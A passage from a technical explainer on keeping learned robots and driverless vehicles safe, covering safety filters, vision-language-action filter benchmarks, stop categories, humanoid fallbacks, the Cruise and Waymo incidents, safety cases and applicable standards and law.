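Here d is the distance to the person, v is the machine's speed and a is the deceleration its brakes can provide. Since v²/(2a) is the braking distance, h is the space that would be left after an emergency stop. The machine is safe as long as h is not negative.

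The filter lets h shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the constant γ. At worst, h then decays like e^(−γt), which approaches zero and never passes it. To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the machine's acceleration. The distance falls at a rate of v and the braking distance grows at vu/a, so h changes at −v − vu/a. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

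u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table shows this limit for a machine that moves at 1 metre a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, with γ set to 2 per second.

| Distance | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.875 m | Accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² |
| 0.625 m | 0.5 m | Do not accelerate |
| 0.50 m | 0.375 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or more |
| 0.125 m | 0 | Brake at 4 m/s² |

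If the policy's command already meets the requirement, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter picks the nearest command that meets the requirement. For an arm with several joints moving among several obstacles, it minimises the squared difference between its command and the policy's, subject to one such requirement for each obstacle. Standard software solves this type of problem in milliseconds.

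A load makes the filter wrong without causing an error message. Suppose a heavy load reduces the machine's braking from 4 to 2.5 metres per second squared, and nobody changes the filter. At 1 metre per second, the filter still allows a distance of 0.125 metres, but the loaded machine needs 0.2 metres to stop. Even braking fully, it hits a person 0.125 metres away at 0.61 metres per second.

A simple test could miss this error. If the loaded machine approaches a dummy at 1 metre a second from several metres away, the filter in the table slows it so early that it never has to brake harder than about 1.3 metres per second squared, and it would pass every time. The error appears only when someone steps out 15 centimetres in front of the machine.

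Setting the filter for the heaviest load removes the error but slows the machine near people even when it carries nothing. The highest speed at a given distance is √(2ad), so assuming a = 2.5 instead of 4 lowers that speed by 21%. Measuring the load and updating a would avoid the unnecessary slowdown, but safety would then depend on the measurement.

The function also assumes that the person stands still. Even unloaded, the machine takes a quarter of a second to stop from 1 metre a second. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 40 centimetres. A filter that allows for people moving has to subtract that distance too, as the separation formula does.

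### Predictive safety filters

A good function h is easy to find for a machine that moves in a straight line but hard to find for a humanoid carrying a tray. A predictive safety filter searches for an escape route at every step instead of using h. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2021).

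The filter uses a model of the machine to search for a short sequence of commands that keeps the machine within every limit and brings it to a state known to be safe, such as standing still in an empty area. The first command in the sequence must be as close as possible to the policy's command. The machine carries out only that first command, and the filter then searches again.

The rest of the sequence is the backup. If the next search finds nothing or takes too long, the robot follows the previous sequence to its safe end. As long as the model is correct and the first search succeeds, the robot always has a safe sequence to follow. It can also move less cautiously than under a rule that can only brake. With a shelf half a metre ahead and open floor to the left, it can steer around the shelf without slowing down.

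This method takes computing time and relies heavily on its model of the robot. If that model is built for an empty gripper, the escape route may require a turn that a loaded robot can't make without tipping over. Robust versions allow for model error up to a set bound and keep further from every limit, which again reduces the robot's freedom.

### A following distance for cars

Cars can't keep everyone at stopping distance, because traffic would stand still. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a different standard in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety asks that an automated car never cause a crash, given reasonable assumptions about how others will behave. Its rule for following another vehicle is:

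d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a_max. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

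Suppose an automated car is following another car, both at 30 metres a second (67 mph). The automated car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The automated car travels 15.25 metres before braking and 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The required gap is therefore 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds. Human drivers in busy traffic often leave less, so others will pull into the gap and the automated car will have to drop back again.

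For a loaded lorry that can count on braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the required gap is 119 metres. If its software is still set for 4, it follows at 79 metres, and in an emergency stop it hits the vehicle in front at about 35 mph. A car whose software is set on the assumption that it will always brake at 6 needs a gap of only 39 metres. A developer can therefore make a car follow more closely by choosing more optimistic numbers, without changing the rule.

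The model also has rules for cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is limited, but they apply only to what the car has perceived. In the Waymo collision at the police-controlled junction, a rule about giving way could have applied only if the car had registered the officer's signal.

### Testing filters on vision-language-action models

Safety filters are particularly hard to apply to VLAs because the formula for h needs a distance in metres, but the policy works from camera images and a text instruction. Whether the robot should touch or avoid an object also depends on the instruction. A robot told to pick up a bowl has to touch that bowl and avoid the milk carton next to it.

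*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to the output of π0.5. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the single object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and two depth measurements from different sides give its position. The software fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and the filter corrects any command that would make the ellipsoids touch. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

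The researchers tested AEGIS in 1,600 attempts on SafeLIBERO, their version of the LIBERO simulation with everyday objects as obstacles. Where the gripper could move and turn freely, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, mainly because an unfiltered arm often knocks an obstacle into its own way and can't finish. But on long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy may never recover.

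*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In the tests, these conditions did not always hold, and nearly a third of the filtered runs ended with a collision. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the ellipsoid was too small. One cleaning step discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre, which could easily remove a handle. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

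AEGIS also has a problem with moving obstacles, because it locates an obstacle only once. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks every object at each step. The researchers found that one small part of π0.5's network reliably attends to the object the robot is about to handle. Their filter uses this signal to exclude that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. They compared it with a filter that places a single obstacle once at the start, using its exact position from the simulator. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks, as percentages of attempts.

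| Filter | Still obstacle: collided | Still obstacle: succeeded without collision | Moving obstacle: collided | Moving obstacle: succeeded without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 16 | 76 | 21 |
| Obstacle located once | 21 | 59 | 71 | 26 |
| Every object tracked | 27 | 57 | 27 | 56 |

The filter that located the obstacle only once was almost useless when the obstacle moved, because it kept the arm away from where the obstacle had been. Continuous tracking helped a lot, but more than a quarter of runs still ended in a collision, even though the researchers made the obstacles slower than the arm so that a competent filter should succeed. Tracking and filtering take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, which leaves one millisecond for any delay.

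*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English et al., 2026) describes a method that steers the policy while it generates its actions. On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of runs had no collision, and the task success rate was 81.6%. The method's advantage over those that correct one step at a time is largest on long tasks, which suggests that a small, early correction leaves the policy in more familiar positions than a large, late one.

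The benchmark puts an obstacle in the robot's way every time, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. They show how far the filters fall short of the reliability of a safety-rated speed limit. The obstacles were household objects, so the results don't show how well the filters would protect a hand.

### Training a policy to be safer

Developers can also train the policy itself to avoid danger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning in simulated homes, where a robot had to find and fetch objects. The robot received a reward for completing the task and a cost whenever it hit something or disturbed an unrelated object. Training looked for the policy with:

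the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ b

The method penalizes the cost and raises the penalty while the average cost is above the limit b. The researchers set b at a fifth of the cost that a policy trained only for reward incurs.

Across three kinds of task, the safety-trained policy's cost was 83.58% lower than the reward-only policy's, and it completed slightly more tasks. The worst runs improved the most, with the highest cost in any run falling to a thirty-fifth of its former level. On tasks that were impossible to complete, the average cost was 2.2 for the safety-trained policy and 71.7 for the reward-only one. Staying safe during failure matters because the earlier camera-fault experiments showed that failing policies can also produce violent movements.

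But the limit applies to the average penalty across runs. In the object-finding task it was about 2.3, so 99 runs with no penalty and one with a penalty of 200 would average 2 and satisfy it. The trained policy averaged 1.85. When the researchers changed the colours in the rooms, the average rose to 3.1, above the limit, and nothing in the robot intervened. The policy had also learned mainly from the hazards it met in training. A version trained in simple rooms without special hazards had a penalty of 5.0, nearly three times the original's 1.85.

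*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) judges safety by the worst moment ahead instead of by an average. It trains a second network to estimate whether any sequence of actions could still keep the robot safe from its current position. If so, training improves only task performance, and otherwise it improves only recovery. Across five sets of tasks, the penalty for unsafe behaviour was 57% lower than with *SafeVLA*.

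The robot still runs without a filter, so safer behaviour is more likely but not guaranteed. A vision-language model estimates danger by rating images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the second network inherits its errors. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves safety training into a learned world model. This removes the need for a conventional simulator, but the training may suffer because such models tend to predict success.

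Training and filtering work well together because a policy trained to keep its distance triggers the filter less often and spends less time in the unfamiliar positions where tasks failed under AEGIS. But only the limit can support a claim about injuries, because a developer can state in advance what the limit prevents and under which conditions.

### Where the guarantees fail

A guarantee about distance depends on an accurate measurement of that distance. Suppose the sensors tell the filter from the earlier example that a person is 12.5 centimetres away, the shortest distance in which the machine can stop from 1 metre a second. If that measurement is 10 centimetres too long, the machine brakes as hard as it can and still hits the person at 0.89 metres a second. If the sensors miss the person, the filter cannot calculate h and passes every command unchanged.

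A frozen camera is especially dangerous if the filter and the policy share it. The arm keeps moving while the image shows a person where she was, so the calculated distance between them may be seconds out of date. One remedy is to approve an action only if it is safe in every situation that the evidence allows. Half a second after the last valid image, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second could be 80 centimetres from her recorded position, so the filter has to allow for her being anywhere within that distance. The robot then slows down or stops whenever its information becomes too old, which often happens when nobody is there.

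Mass and friction cause errors even when the sensors work. A wheeled robot needs a friction coefficient of about 0.4 to brake at 4 metres per second squared. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, its braking distance doubles. Extra load can affect its braking less than an arm's, because the weight also presses the wheels harder against the floor. The load still lengthens the braking distance if the motors are too weak to use that grip.

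The filters tested on VLAs don't account for mass. AEGIS assumes that the gripper moves at exactly the commanded speed, which is false if the weight of a full kettle makes the arm lag. Its ellipsoid around the gripper also stays the same size when the gripper picks something up. Calculations for industrial robots are stricter about this. In *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, the space that a robot may sweep through while stopping includes the tool and any part attached to it.

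The hardest failures to prevent involve hazards that nobody wrote down. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't prevent collisions with the elbow or upper arm. The filter also passes on the command to open the gripper unchanged, so it can't stop the robot from dropping something on someone's foot. Similarly, a filter that keeps the gripper at least 20 centimetres from every person would still let it pour boiling water on someone from 30 centimetres away.

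Engineers can add a rule for each hazard they think of, but every rule removes some of the robot's possible actions, and sometimes the rules together leave none. In that case, Park and colleagues' filter stops all movement. This works for an arm bolted to a table, as long as whatever it is holding can safely stay in the air.

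## Why stopping is not always safe

Most of the safeguards described so far work by stopping the machine. This is nearly always right for an arm that is bolted to the floor and holding nothing. But a walking robot without power falls over, a gripper without power may drop its load, and a lorry stopped on a motorway blocks the traffic behind it. A fallback is what a machine does once engineers can no longer rely on its policy. They have to design it without knowing what will go wrong.

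### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control, and then the power goes off. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors stay powered afterwards. The same choice arises for lorries on public roads, which the standard doesn't cover.

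| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes lock the joints, perhaps off the planned path | Stops on its path, then locks | Motors hold it still, ready to resume |
| Arm holding a heavy object | Drops the object unless the grip needs no power | Stops smoothly, but the grip must still hold without power | Holds the object while the power lasts |
| Walking robot | Falls | Can sit down before the power goes off | Keeps balancing and may still step or fall |
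| Lorry at 65 mph | May lose its steering while still moving | Steers to a stop, then parks | Stops with steering and brakes ready for use |

A category 0 stop works even if the software has crashed. Many industrial arms have joint brakes that a spring presses shut and an electromagnet holds open, so they close when the current stops. But the joints may stop at different times, which can take the gripper off its path. A category 1 stop avoids this deviation but relies on the motor drives for a little longer. After a category 2 stop, a fault could set the arm moving again, so a safety circuit has to check that it stays still.

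None of the three frees a trapped hand. If a robot arm has clamped someone against a table, the brakes lock the arm there until somebody releases them.

### Holding a load without power

A suction gripper holds a box only while its vacuum lasts, and electric fingers may relax when their motor loses power. Designers can keep the fingers closed with a spring, or with a screw drive that the load can't turn backwards. A hoist needs a brake to hold its load when the motor loses power, but the brake takes time to close. If that takes a tenth of a second, the load can fall 5 centimetres and reach 1 metre a second before the brake begins to slow it.

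A sudden stop can make a robot arm lose its load. In the earlier example, each finger had to squeeze with 98 newtons to hold a 10-kilogram box still. If the arm is moving horizontally, parallel to the faces of the fingers, and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, each finger must squeeze with 140 newtons. A gripper set to 120 newtons could hold the box during gentle movement but let it slip during an emergency stop.

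### Machines that need power to stand

If a walking robot loses power and its joints turn limp, its knees fold and it can collapse within a second. Brakes that lock the joints don't solve the problem, because a robot that is walking has to take another step to come to rest. A simple model of balance gives the position of that step:

x = v√(h/g)

Here x is how far ahead of its centre of mass the robot must put its foot to stop, v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot walking at 1 metre a second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground must step 30 centimetres ahead. If its toes reach only 10 centimetres ahead, it can stop without taking a step only if it is moving slower than 0.33 metres a second. Above that speed, it falls over if it locks its joints in mid-stride.

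The American company Agility Robotics makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. The newest model, Digit 5, is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kilograms, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. If it toppled stiffly, it would release about 1,150 joules, nearly three times as much as the Unitree H1 in the earlier calculation. Carrying a load makes it harder for the robot to keep its balance during a stop. To hold 22.7 kilograms half a metre in front of its feet, it has to shift its own weight back by about 9 centimetres. If the gripper then lets go, the robot starts to fall backwards.

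### A robot that sits down

Agility Robotics encountered this problem in service. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that an early Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes how the company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until Digit can stop without falling. Digit's safety functions meet level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, but Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

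Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work alongside people. It can stop or sit down when its sensors detect someone nearby (Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026)). TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes graded reactions, in which the robot moves aside or stands still for a person at a distance and may sit if the person comes very close. Sitting is a sensible fallback because a seated robot doesn't fall as far and can switch off its motors.

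Neither Agility's account nor Claims Journal gives a detection distance, a time to sit down or a rate of missed people. A rough calculation shows why these figures matter. If the robot lowers its body half a metre, speeding up and then slowing down at 3 metres per second squared, sitting takes 0.8 seconds. If detection takes another 0.2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 metres before the robot is seated. With the allowances for reach and sensor error from the robot-arm example, detection must begin when the person is about 2.6 metres away, or further if the robot is walking towards them. At that distance, a robot in a narrow aisle might have to spend much of its time sitting down.

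Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if none of them had failed dangerously, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit no lower than one dangerous failure per 22,000 hours, and those hours come from earlier models behind barriers. The new fallback also depends on a learned system that detects people. Agility's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robot must first recognise a human as a human and "not a stone pillar". If it gets that wrong, nothing triggers it to sit. Sitting also requires a floor under the robot, which the suspended H1 did not have.

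No finished standard covers robots that could become unstable without power. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots of this kind, but only for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Even if it were finished on schedule in 2028, the standard would not cover humanoids in homes.

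### Where a vehicle should stop

A driverless vehicle's fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, this is not necessarily the least risky state.

A lorry at 65 mph that brakes at 3 metres per second squared takes almost 10 seconds and 140 metres to stop, and it has to steer throughout. Suppose it has 55 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. If its steering fails on a bend with a radius of one kilometre and it runs straight on, it leaves the lane in just over a second. A vehicle without a driver therefore needs a second steering motor, a second brake controller and a separate power supply for them.

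Backups protect people only if someone knows they work. Suppose each steering motor fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, and the lorry tests the backup before every 10-hour shift. When the main motor fails, the backup has run for an average of five hours since its last test, so the chance that it has already failed is one in 20,000. The lorry would lose both motors about once in 2 billion hours. If nobody tested the backup during a year of 3,000 hours, the lorry would lose both about once in 7 million hours.

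A vehicle whose steering and brakes still work can stop in its lane, pull over or continue slowly. Stopping in lane requires the least knowledge of the surroundings, but it leaves an obstacle in the road. A driver approaching at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs 104 metres to stop, and may not be able to see that far around a bend. Pulling over clears the lane, but it requires a hard shoulder and sensors that can confirm the shoulder is empty. Continuing at 20 mph to an exit two miles away takes six minutes, whereas a stationary lorry might wait an hour for recovery. Moving at that speed also means that traffic behind closes at 45 mph instead of 65. But the vehicle has to drive those two miles with the fault that interrupted normal driving. If its cameras have failed, stopping in lane may be the least bad option.

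### The Cruise collision

An empty robotaxi caused serious injury by pulling over in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. Its operator, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, and Koopman assembled a timeline from the two investigations. Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise (Smith, 2024), and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

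A woman crossing against the signal had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
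| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to rest with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It dragged her because the software classified the impact as a side collision and responded by pulling over. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs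 throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

The choice of fallback thus depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of her. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system apparently ran as built. A backup computer running the same perception software would probably have pulled the car over too.

As the car dragged the woman, her body held it back and a front wheel spun. The software could detect this without recognising a person, and treated it as a fault in the car's motion. Without that reaction, the car might have dragged her farther, up to 30 metres.

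A better rule, which would have needed less information, is to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person until someone has checked. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff, even if this blocks traffic, and suggests that public criticism of earlier stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. In this case, ten seconds would probably have been enough. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and according to the Quinn Emanuel report, one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over.

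California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show the full video but never pointed out the dragging, and found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead.

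### What a person at a distance can do

Companies differ in how much control they give to remote staff. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) explains that Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car when it meets an unusual situation. They can help with a blocked street, where nothing gets worse while the car waits. After a crash, they can keep the car still and call an ambulance. In the Cruise crash, a bystander alerted the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise's staff had called them.

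Remote staff can seldom prevent a failure that lasts a second. Suppose someone is already watching a car's video, which arrives after 0.3 seconds. If they react in 1.5 seconds and their command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 30 mph travels 25 metres before it receives the command. If the connection takes five seconds, as Cruise's may have, the car travels 67 metres before remote staff see anything. An emergency-stop button beside a robot arm also takes time to reach. If the worker needs a second, an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels a metre first.

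A person in the vehicle can act without the network delay. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps slowed the Cruise car before it hit the woman. This is plausible for the dragging, since a driver would have had nearly two seconds after the impact and would have known something was badly wrong. But the driver has to be paying attention, and Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone. Staying attentive also gets harder as the system's driving improves.

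### Many machines stopping together

Asking for help also works badly when hundreds of cars do it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests delayed the answers. Cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on.

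CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. The true number may be higher, because according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), a Waymo lawyer declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. In the same article, a city supervisor said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles on their way to a burning substation.

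Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, while CBS News says the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, so both problems may have occurred. In either case, the cars were waiting for an answer from outside the vehicle.

Waymo told the March 2026 hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, which numbered more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle about 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, the fleet sends about 42 a minute, well within that capacity. But if 700 cars each drive for a minute between junctions where the traffic lights are out, and send a request at every one, each car waits about three and a half minutes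 for someone to take its request, even if the rest of the fleet sends none.

How often single cars stall does not show how often many will stall together. If 1,000 cars each stalled for one minute a day at random, the chance of finding ten stalled at the same moment would be about four in a billion, but a power cut affects all of them at once. Stalled cars can also trap each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first.

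Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the cars' software determined when they had to request remote help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations (Cyprus Mail). More staff would shorten the queue of requests but wouldn't help if the network failed. A car that can find a safe place to park on its own is protected against both long queues and network failures. The engineering professor Billy Riggs told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection.

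Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and later updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts (Smart Cities Dive). The update addresses one cause that can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*).

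Warehouse robots could stop together too. Agility added its category 1 stop partly for cases when communication with Digit fails. If one wireless network serves a whole building, its failure could stop every robot there at once, including any in front of a fire exit.

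## How release is justified and failures are corrected in service

Tests before release can't rule out rare failures, so developers must decide from incomplete evidence whether a machine is safe enough to use, then correct the failures that appear in service. Many set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

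### A small safety case

Suppose a learned policy steers a wheeled robot that carries boxes weighing up to 100 kilograms around a warehouse. The developer claims that each robot will injure someone less than once in a million hours when driving at up to 1.5 metres a second on the warehouse's dry, level floors. Testing that claim directly would take 3 million hours without an injury, so the developer divides it into smaller claims that need less testing.

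The safety argument assumes the policy could command full speed towards a person at any moment, so it relies on a separate laser scanner and brake circuit, rather than the policy, to stop the robot. Someone could still get hurt in four main ways.

| Cause of injury | Evidence | Assumptions | Injuries per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner or brake circuit fails | Failure data for the parts | Staff replace parts on time, and every failure injures someone | 2 |
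| Someone steps out too close for the robot to stop | Counts at the site, force measurements | Once in 1,000 hours, and 1 contact in 10,000 injures | 1 |
| A box falls off | Braking tests with full loads | Once in 10,000 hours, with someone in reach 1 time in 1,000 | 1 |
| The wheels lose their grip | Braking tests on the site's floor | Once in 10,000 hours, with someone in the way 1 time in 1,000 | 1 |

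The total is 5 injuries per 10 million hours, half the limit of 10.

The assumptions matter as much as the tests. If the loaded robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in 86 centimetres, well within the 1.2 metres that the scanner covers. If a wet floor halves its braking, the stopping distance rises to 1.43 metres, and the robot hits a person 1.2 metres away at 0.67 metres per second. Because the claim assumes a dry floor, the warehouse has to keep its floor dry.

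Service data can disprove an assumption long before anyone is injured. Twenty robots running day and night complete 10,000 hours in three weeks. The developer expects people to step out too close to a robot about 10 times in that period. If the logs contain 100 cases, the figure in that line of the table rises from 1 to 10 and the total rises to 14. The claim no longer holds, and the developer has to slow the robots near the racks or withdraw them. UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, calls such measurements safety performance indicators.

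Some of the numbers remain hard to support. Showing by trial that only 1 contact in 10,000 causes an injury would take 30,000 staged contacts without one, so the developer has to rely on the contact model and a low speed near the racks. The sum of the table's lines also leaves out the risk from any hazard not listed.

A safety case can fail badly when its writers set out to confirm that a machine is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards.

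### Aurora's driverless lorries

The American company Aurora began commercial driverless lorry runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, after declaring its safety case for that route complete. Its published framework divides the claim that its lorries are acceptably safe into five parts:

- proficient: the lorry drives safely when everything works
- fail-safe: it reaches a safe state when something breaks
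- continuously improving: the company finds and corrects problems in service
- resilient: the lorry copes with misuse and unavoidable events
- trustworthy: the company's management and culture support the other four

By June 2026 Aurora's lorries had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver. Even if they had no dangerous failures over that distance, the 3/n rule could not put the upper limit on the failure rate below one per 147,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that assessing the death rate would take 275 million miles, about 625 times as far. Aurora's case therefore has to rest mostly on its argument, simulations and tests of backup systems.

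This makes an outside check of the argument valuable, and Aurora obtained an external review in 2026. The reviewer has a disclosed board tie to the company. The tie doesn't make the findings wrong, and readers can allow for it because it was disclosed. But outsiders can't repeat the review without Aurora's full evidence, so they have to rely on the reviewer's judgement, which would be easier to trust without the tie.

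Aurora plans to put another 200 driverless lorries into service by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). If each lorry drives 100,000 miles a year, 200 would need almost 14 years to cover 275 million miles, while 30,000 would need about five weeks. By the time the lorries had driven enough miles to show whether the software was safe, any fault in it would be on the road in thousands of vehicles.

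The federal trucking regulator recently allowed operators of driverless lorries to use cab-mounted warning beacons when a lorry stops on the hard shoulder. In Land Line, Todd Spencer, president of an association of independent truckers, objects to relaxing safety rules for an industry that he says resists "even minimal transparency and accountability". Publishing more of the evidence behind safety cases would answer part of that complaint.

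### What the standards ask for

No single standard covers the whole chain from a learned policy to an injury. The table compares the main ones.

| Standard | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | A risk assessment, reliable safety functions, and contact limits for each application | How to show that a learned policy chooses sensible movements |
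| ISO 3691-4, driverless industrial trucks | Reliable detection of people, braking tests with loads, and marked operating zones | How the policy behaves when no safety function intervenes |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | A search for hazards that arise when nothing has broken | How low the remaining risk must be |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Control of training data, testing and monitoring of the learned parts | Numerical limits, and proof for very rare failures |
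| UL 4600, autonomous products | A complete safety case, independent assessment and indicators from service | Which technology to use, and how safe is safe enough |

ISO 3691-4 is the closest match for the warehouse robot. Its detection tests use cylinders that stand in for a leg and a person lying on the floor. If the robot stops for them, that is evidence that its scanner and brakes work, which is required for the first line of the example safety case. The tests don't show whether the policy will stack a load badly or park in front of a fire exit.

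ISO 21448 deals with failures like the Cruise collision, in which investigators found no broken part. Developers who follow it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and work to reduce both the known hazards and the unknown ones. The heavy tail of rare situations falls in the unknown group, and a developer can only estimate its size. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to the data and training behind a network. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

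The standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in mid-2026. At that stage, experts are still commenting on the text, and national standards bodies have not yet voted on a draft international standard. A company that sells a walking robot before the standard is finished has to justify on its own what the robot does when it loses power.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have a notified body assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", rather than approve them alone. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products.

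The rule applies to a network only if it performs the safety function, which protects people. A network does so if the warehouse robot relies on it alone to recognise a person and stop, but not if it only steers the robot and a conventional scanner stops it. The wording leaves it unclear whether the rule covers a network that no longer changes after training, since its behaviour doesn't evolve in use. Manufacturers can avoid both this doubt and the extra assessment by putting a conventional limit beneath the policy, which is usually also the safer design.

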